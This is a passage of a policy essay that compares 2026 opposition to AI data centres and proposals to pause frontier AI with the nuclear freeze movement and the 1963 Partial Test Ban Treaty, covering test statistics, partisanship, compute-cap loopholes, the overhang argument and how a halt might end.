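Most of these voters seem to have been weighing local harms. The most common approach, particularly in the Midwest, was to cap a data centre's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Such a cap makes sense for someone who fears a higher bill or a power cut, but someone who fears superintelligence would want to know what the computers inside are doing. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, said people brought up utility bills and data centres "almost every time" (Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026)). In Ohio, where about half the measures were, Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, said people in cities, suburbs and farming areas were equally worried about bills and the grid.

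One poll suggests that AI itself mattered too. More than half of midterm voters called "AI and data centers" a major or crucial factor in their vote, according to Mother Jones. But the question combined AI with data centers, so the result doesn't show how many voters had frontier models in mind.

In the freeze referendums, such as the one in Massachusetts in 1982, voters were giving an opinion on national policy rather than deciding whether to allow a missile factory nearby. Although the results had little legal force, they showed clearly what voters thought of the freeze. Votes on data centres are often binding, but they are little evidence of whether voters want the United States to stop training more capable models.

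Local objections can still disrupt a national programme. Ranchers and the Mormon Church opposed the plan to move MX missiles around Utah and Nevada, partly because of the land and water it would use, and Reagan dropped the plan in 1981. But the Air Force put 50 of the missiles in existing silos in Wyoming. Similarly, an AI company refused by one town can build in the next county, because the demand for the data centre remains. According to National Law Review, the restrictions should make existing data centres more valuable because they will face less competition.

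Even winning a binding vote may not stop a project. In Adams County, Ohio, residents who wanted to block an Amazon data centre spent most of 2026 drafting zoning rules and won the vote in November. They then asked the township's trustees for a one-year moratorium. The trustees took no action, and Amazon's lawyers said the company would seek permission to continue under the new rules (WCPO, *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting*, 2026).

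Understanding AI doubted in the spring that such residents would join a wider movement. Once they have stopped a local data centre, they may lose interest in AI as a whole. Some AI safety advocates also think complaints about water use are greatly exaggerated, which makes an alliance awkward. The November results don't resolve this doubt, because they show how many people oppose data centres but not how many of them would work for a pause.

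### Is AI becoming a party issue?

In about four years, the freeze went from a proposal that Reagan voters supported to a Democratic campaign promise. AI politics shows signs of the same change, but opposition to data centres and support for halting frontier models are not equally partisan.

Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. Most Republicans don't want one in their own community. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri have criticised the AI industry. Still, Democrats gained most from the issue in November. Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers", and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after calling for an immediate moratorium. Trump says communities that reject data centres are destined to become "backwards and poor". Elon Musk spent $474 million on Republicans,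 conservative groups and candidates who favour AI.

Support for a halt to frontier development has a narrower base. Its leading advocates in Congress are Sanders and other progressives. According to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*, a Romanian summary of an Axios report, Sanders planned to tell the Senate on 2 December that AI is a national emergency and to reintroduce his bill next year. The idea is gaining ground among progressives, and Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, has backed similar proposals. Progressive groups are also pressing candidates to support regulation. In October one of them, Guardrails Action, threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to candidates who did not commit to AI safety rules, according to Gold's *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (2026).

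Industry leaders complicate this division, because a Republican can now support limits on AI by agreeing with a chief executive rather than with Sanders. The law that Amodei proposed in November would let the government halt the development of a model too powerful to contain, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he also delayed the start of his own company's next training run by at least six weeks. In the 1980s, no president of a missile manufacturer asked Congress to let the government stop his production line.

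Party support helps a campaign. The freeze could not have passed the House without the Democrats, and the Democratic victories have made AI safety legislation more likely. But a treaty would need Republican votes in the Senate, as the test ban did, and the next president may be a Republican. In 1984 the freeze campaign had the support of the Democratic nominee, but it had no way to influence Reagan, who beat him. When Sanders reintroduces his bill, the number of Republican co-sponsors will be a better guide to its chances than the size of the next march.

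## What did the 1963 treaty leave undone, and would a partial AI ban do the same?

The Partial Test Ban Treaty ended nearly all fallout, but the three governments that negotiated it carried out about twice as many nuclear tests after 1963 as before. They tested underground, and most people stopped noticing. A ban on one part of AI development could have a similar result if companies can continue the work in another form.

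### Less fallout

UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that assesses radiation exposure, estimates that fallout gave the average person 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, the worst year, and about 0.005 in 2000. By 1967 strontium-90 was settling on the ground at roughly a tenth of its 1963 rate. Carbon-14, another radioactive product of the tests, declined more slowly. The tests had almost doubled the amount in the Northern Hemisphere's air, and plants and oceans took decades to absorb the excess.

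The treaty explains only part of this decline. The Soviet Union had held its last atmospheric test in December 1962, and the United States had stopped in November, apart from four small surface experiments in 1963. Fallout would therefore have begun to decline soon even without the treaty, as it had during the moratorium. This time, however, none of the three powers ever resumed atmospheric testing.

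Edward Lewis's estimate of two extra leukaemia cases a year per million people for each rem, again applied over 20 years, gives a rough idea of what that was worth:

- The dose in 1963 was 0.011 rem, so the added risk over 20 years was 0.011 × 2 × 20, or 0.44 cases per million people.
- With a world population of about 3.2 billion, that makes about 1,400 cases, nearly all of them fatal at the time.

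If Lewis was right about low doses, each further year of fallout at the 1963 level would have caused about 1,400 deaths from leukaemia, as well as deaths from other cancers.

France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980. But they started late and tested much less than the superpowers, so by UNSCEAR's figures their explosions account for only about 7% of the explosive power of all atmospheric tests. Fallout remained a political issue in countries near France's Pacific test site. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and France moved its tests underground after its 1974 series.

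### More tests

The table adds up the yearly counts in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997) and leaves out the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

| State | Above ground or under water, to 1963 | Underground, to 1963 | Above ground, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
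| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |

The 1963 treaty clearly didn't stop the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing as often as they wanted. They averaged 31 tests a year from 1945 to 1963 and 41 a year from 1964 to 1992. The increase doesn't mean the treaty caused more testing, since the first period includes the moratorium and several years when few countries had a bomb to test, and no later year came close to the 1962 total.

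According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, the vast majority of nuclear tests served to develop weapons or to study their effects. After 1963, American designers used underground tests to make warheads small enough for one missile to carry several, and in 1970 the United States deployed the first long-range missiles that could send each warhead to a different target. The Soviet Union followed within a few years. The treaty was a success for people who opposed the bomb because of fallout, but the danger of nuclear war, which worried other opponents, grew.

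Underground tests can also release a lot of radioactive debris if they vent to the surface, according to the United Nations. In December 1970, an American test called Baneberry opened a crack in the Nevada desert and sent a radioactive cloud about three kilometres into the air.

### Why the movement shrank

In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer cites polls in which 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964. He argues that people lost interest because the treaty made the danger seem smaller, tests disappeared from view, and the theory of deterrence was both technical and reassuring. He adds that the Vietnam War later took up activists' time.

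Vietnam was probably not the first cause of the decline in public concern, since American combat troops only arrived there in March 1965. The peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis may have mattered as much as the treaty. Specialists relaxed too. In October 1963 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved its Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its editors think the world is to catastrophe, back from seven minutes before midnight to twelve minutes before.

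In Britain, CND was in trouble before the treaty. It had lost the Labour Party's support in 1961, and its leaders had quarrelled over illegal protest. It held the last of its yearly four-day marches at Easter 1963, and in 1964 it held a one-day event in London instead. By the 1970s it had only a few thousand national members.

Many American campaigners stayed active but moved to other issues. SANE led a large march against the Vietnam War in November 1965, and Women Strike for Peace also turned to the war. At the end of the 1960s, people near Chicago, Seattle and Boston protested when the army planned to put nuclear-armed defensive missiles near their homes, and President Nixon moved the planned sites away from the cities. *30 years later* (2026), from IPPNW, an international federation of doctors against nuclear war, is right that pressure to end all tests continued after 1963, though far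 fewer people were applying it.

The missile protests support Boyer's point about visibility. Americans had just stopped worrying about thousands of warheads in distant silos, yet they quickly organised against a few planned near their suburbs. The parents who had joined the movement because of strontium-90 in milk had got what they wanted, and underground tests in Nevada gave them no comparable reason to stay.

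### Thirty-three years to a full ban

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Designers could still test a more powerful weapon by reducing its yield for the test. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes how arguments about Soviet cheating held up the treaty in the Senate under Reagan. Part of the suspicion arose because American formulas, based on Nevada rock, overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

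By then a protest movement had appeared in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union did most of its testing. In February 1989 radioactive gas leaked from an underground test near Semipalatinsk. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was due to read his work on live television, spoke about the leak instead and called a public meeting. The movement that followed, named Nevada–Semipalatinsk after the two superpowers' test sites, collected more than a million signatures and forced the authorities to cancel most of that year's tests. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990 on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island far from the protesters.

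President Gorbachev declared a moratorium in October 1991. A year later Congress added a nine-month testing halt to a spending bill that President George H. W. Bush wanted, and he signed it. Bill Clinton then extended the halt, and the United States has not carried out a nuclear test since 23 September 1992. The weapons laboratories again received something in return, this time government money for powerful computers and experimental machines so that scientists could maintain the weapons without exploding them.

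The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996. The UN General Assembly endorsed it by 158 votes to 3 and Clinton signed it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. The treaty can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

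A full ban was not on offer in 1963 because the two sides could not agree on inspections, and campaigners who held out for one would have risked more fallout. The stronger criticism is that governments kept the exemption for underground tests in the following decades, even as seismologists became much better at identifying underground explosions, which weakened the original excuse for it. The parties had also committed in the treaty's preamble to keep negotiating an end to all tests, but without a mass movement behind it, that promise had little effect for most of three decades.

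### Nuclear testing in 2026

No state has carried out a confirmed nuclear test since North Korea's in September 2017. On 30 October 2025, however, Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, often without exploding them. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile tests. A few days later, his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

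In February 2026 the United States accused China of having secretly exploded a very small bomb at Lop Nur, its old test site, in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in an October speech that data from the test ban's monitoring network and other seismic stations are inconclusive (*The CTBT at 30*, 2026). The comprehensive test ban treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspicious site, but only once it is in force. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed such a visit in Namibia this autumn, the head of the test ban organisation told Черненко (*«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*).

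American policy on nuclear testing remains unsettled. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reports that Christopher Yeaw, the senior State Department official for arms control, thinks suspected Chinese tests justify preparing to resume explosive testing. In a September speech, *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Kimball said that the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive tests this year, though he believed the White House was still exploring them. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

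If the United States resumed nuclear testing, other countries would probably follow. Russia has promised to do so, according to Коммерсантъ's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists expect rivals to use the opportunity to catch up with American knowledge. China would have the most to learn, since it has carried out 45 tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States.

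New START, the last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no treaty talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The 1963 partial ban is still in force, but underground tests are covered by a moratorium that any president can end.

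### What would a partial AI ban leave running?

The 1963 treaty was worth having even though testing continued, because underground tests spread little fallout. A partial AI ban is useful in the same way if the work it permits is less dangerous than the work it stops.

**A compute cap** would stop the largest training runs. Developers could still look for better algorithms and better data, and because of this Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that a cap would not pause AI development even if it were lower than today's usual training runs. They could also spend more computing when people use a model. A model can work through a problem at greater length, or try it many times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of attempts, and a program can check each answer:

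- In one attempt, its chance of success is 5%.
- In 50 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so its chance of success is about 92%.

The model has become far more useful without any further training. In practice, repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain is smaller, and many tasks have no reliable way to check the answers. But a developer could still collect the correct answers and train the next model on them while staying under the cap. Countries outside the agreement could continue with larger training runs, as France and China did with open-air nuclear tests, but they would first need the chips.

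A data-centre moratorium such as the Sanders bill would leave existing data centres running. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 30% of them for training and the rest mainly for customers. It could double its training compute without building anything by raising that share to 60%, though it would lose sales. The moratorium would restrict companies more each year, because the bill also forbids upgrades. Companies would then want to build abroad. The bill's ban on exporting hardware would make that difficult, but it would not stop China from filling data centres with its own chips.

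Of the AI proposals, a halt to data centre construction comes closest to repeating the history of 1963. It would keep the local harms that most opponents complain about from spreading, and many of them could reasonably be satisfied while companies trained better models in the data centres they already have. Underground testing was a safer version of what people had opposed, whereas this continued training is what people who fear superintelligence worry about most.

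A ban limited to superintelligence would let developers continue almost everything they do now, including using AI to improve AI. They would not need to move their work until a model came close to the legal definition. A company would then have good reason to argue that its model fell just short, and regulators would face a harder version of the dispute over whether Soviet tests exceeded 150 kilotons. The ban would not address AI's effects on jobs, its use in surveillance, or chatbots for children.

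A ban limited to superintelligence would cost most companies little today, which makes it easier to pass, but the movement could still lose supporters who think the problem is solved. After 1963, parents could see from measurements of fallout in milk that the treaty was working. Nobody could measure the success of a superintelligence ban in the same way, because the world would look much the same with or without it until somebody broke it.

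Campaigners could reduce this risk by building the next step into the first law. A promise of further talks is too weak, as the 1963 treaty showed. For example, the law could set a compute cap that falls each year unless governments vote to keep it where it is. Further cuts would then not depend on the movement staying large.

### Would a pause end in a sudden jump?

Critics of a pause argue that chip production and research would continue during it, so when it ended, developers could use the accumulated chips and ideas all at once to produce a model far more capable than any before it. Society would have had no chance to get used to the steps in between. In February 2023 Sam Altman made the related argument that building general AI sooner would mean "less of a compute overhang", meaning fewer chips would already be available when developers found a method that could exploit them.

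The size of the jump depends on what happens during the pause. Suppose that without a pause, the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold each year and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful. Together, these increase effective compute twelvefold a year. Now suppose that every developer pauses for three years and then uses everything it has stored. The numbers for the pause are invented.

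| During the pause | Yearly growth in what developers could use | Jump at the end | Delay compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms advance as fast as before | 12 times | 1,728 times | None |
| Available compute doubles each year, and algorithms improve by half | 3 times | 27 times | About 20 months |
| Nobody adds training chips, and algorithms improve by half | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | About 30 months |

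In the first case the critics are right, and the pause does more harm than good if gradual change is safer. The second case is mixed, because AI ends up 20 months behind where it would have been, but about 16 months of normal progress arrive at once. In the third case the jump is smaller than a normal year's progress. The critics' argument therefore depends heavily on whether chips are limited. It applies most strongly to a pause that covers only training runs, because companies would still buy chips to serve customers.

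The nuclear moratorium gives some support to both sides. Testing surged when it ended, but not enough to make up for the lost time. The three powers averaged about 85 tests a year in 1957 and 1958, a rate that would have produced about 342 tests from 1959 to 1962. They carried out 246, nearly all of them in the last 16 months. However, the number of tests is a crude measure of progress, and some of the new designs had benefited from the extra years of thought.

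Another case is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the number and size of warships. Aircraft improved greatly while it was in force, and it lapsed at the end of 1936. The United States entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and built more than 20 others by 1945, counting the light ones. But it would surely have built carriers quickly after Pearl Harbor with or without an earlier treaty, so this case is weak evidence that a jump would follow an AI pause.

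Supporters of a pause also reply that governments could lift the limits gradually, raising a compute cap in steps and testing the models at each one. They add that researchers would use the time to make AI safer. Whether researchers could do so is less certain, because some faults may show up only in models more capable than those available to study during the pause.

### How should a halt end?

In July 2026, Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, examined eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specifies what would count as success and so end the agreement. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave. The 1963 treaty similarly has no time limit and allows a party to withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests.

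That suits a ban which governments mean to keep for ever. Most people who want to limit AI expect to relax the limits one day, so they need a rule for deciding when. Finke judges possible rules by whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them. No rule does well on all four counts:

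- A fixed end date is clear and familiar, but it has no connection with whether AI has become safe. Developers who expect the limits to expire can also spend the last months preparing to race, which would add to the jump.
- Progress in safety, as judged by a council of experts, tracks the danger best. But governments may not accept the council's verdict, and researchers don't yet agree on what would be enough.
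- A period without serious accidents is easy to check. It says little about the more powerful models that developers would build next, and someone who wanted to prolong the limits could cause an accident on purpose.
- A single international project to develop AI would remove the race between companies, but it would take an unusual degree of trust, and any state whose membership was essential could block it.

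Finke recommends that an agreement between the NATO countries and China limit AI development for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the limits for two years or let the agreement end. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

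Under this plan, a designated body would judge whether the conditions had been met, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence leaves open who would decide. The plan also imposes limits before the hardest argument is settled, which is sensible when experts disagree and the technology is moving fast.

Its weak point is that an extension needs agreement, so a government that wanted to race again could reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to run out. Finke suggests that the consent of only some members might be enough, but it is hard to imagine a group with that power excluding the United States or China.
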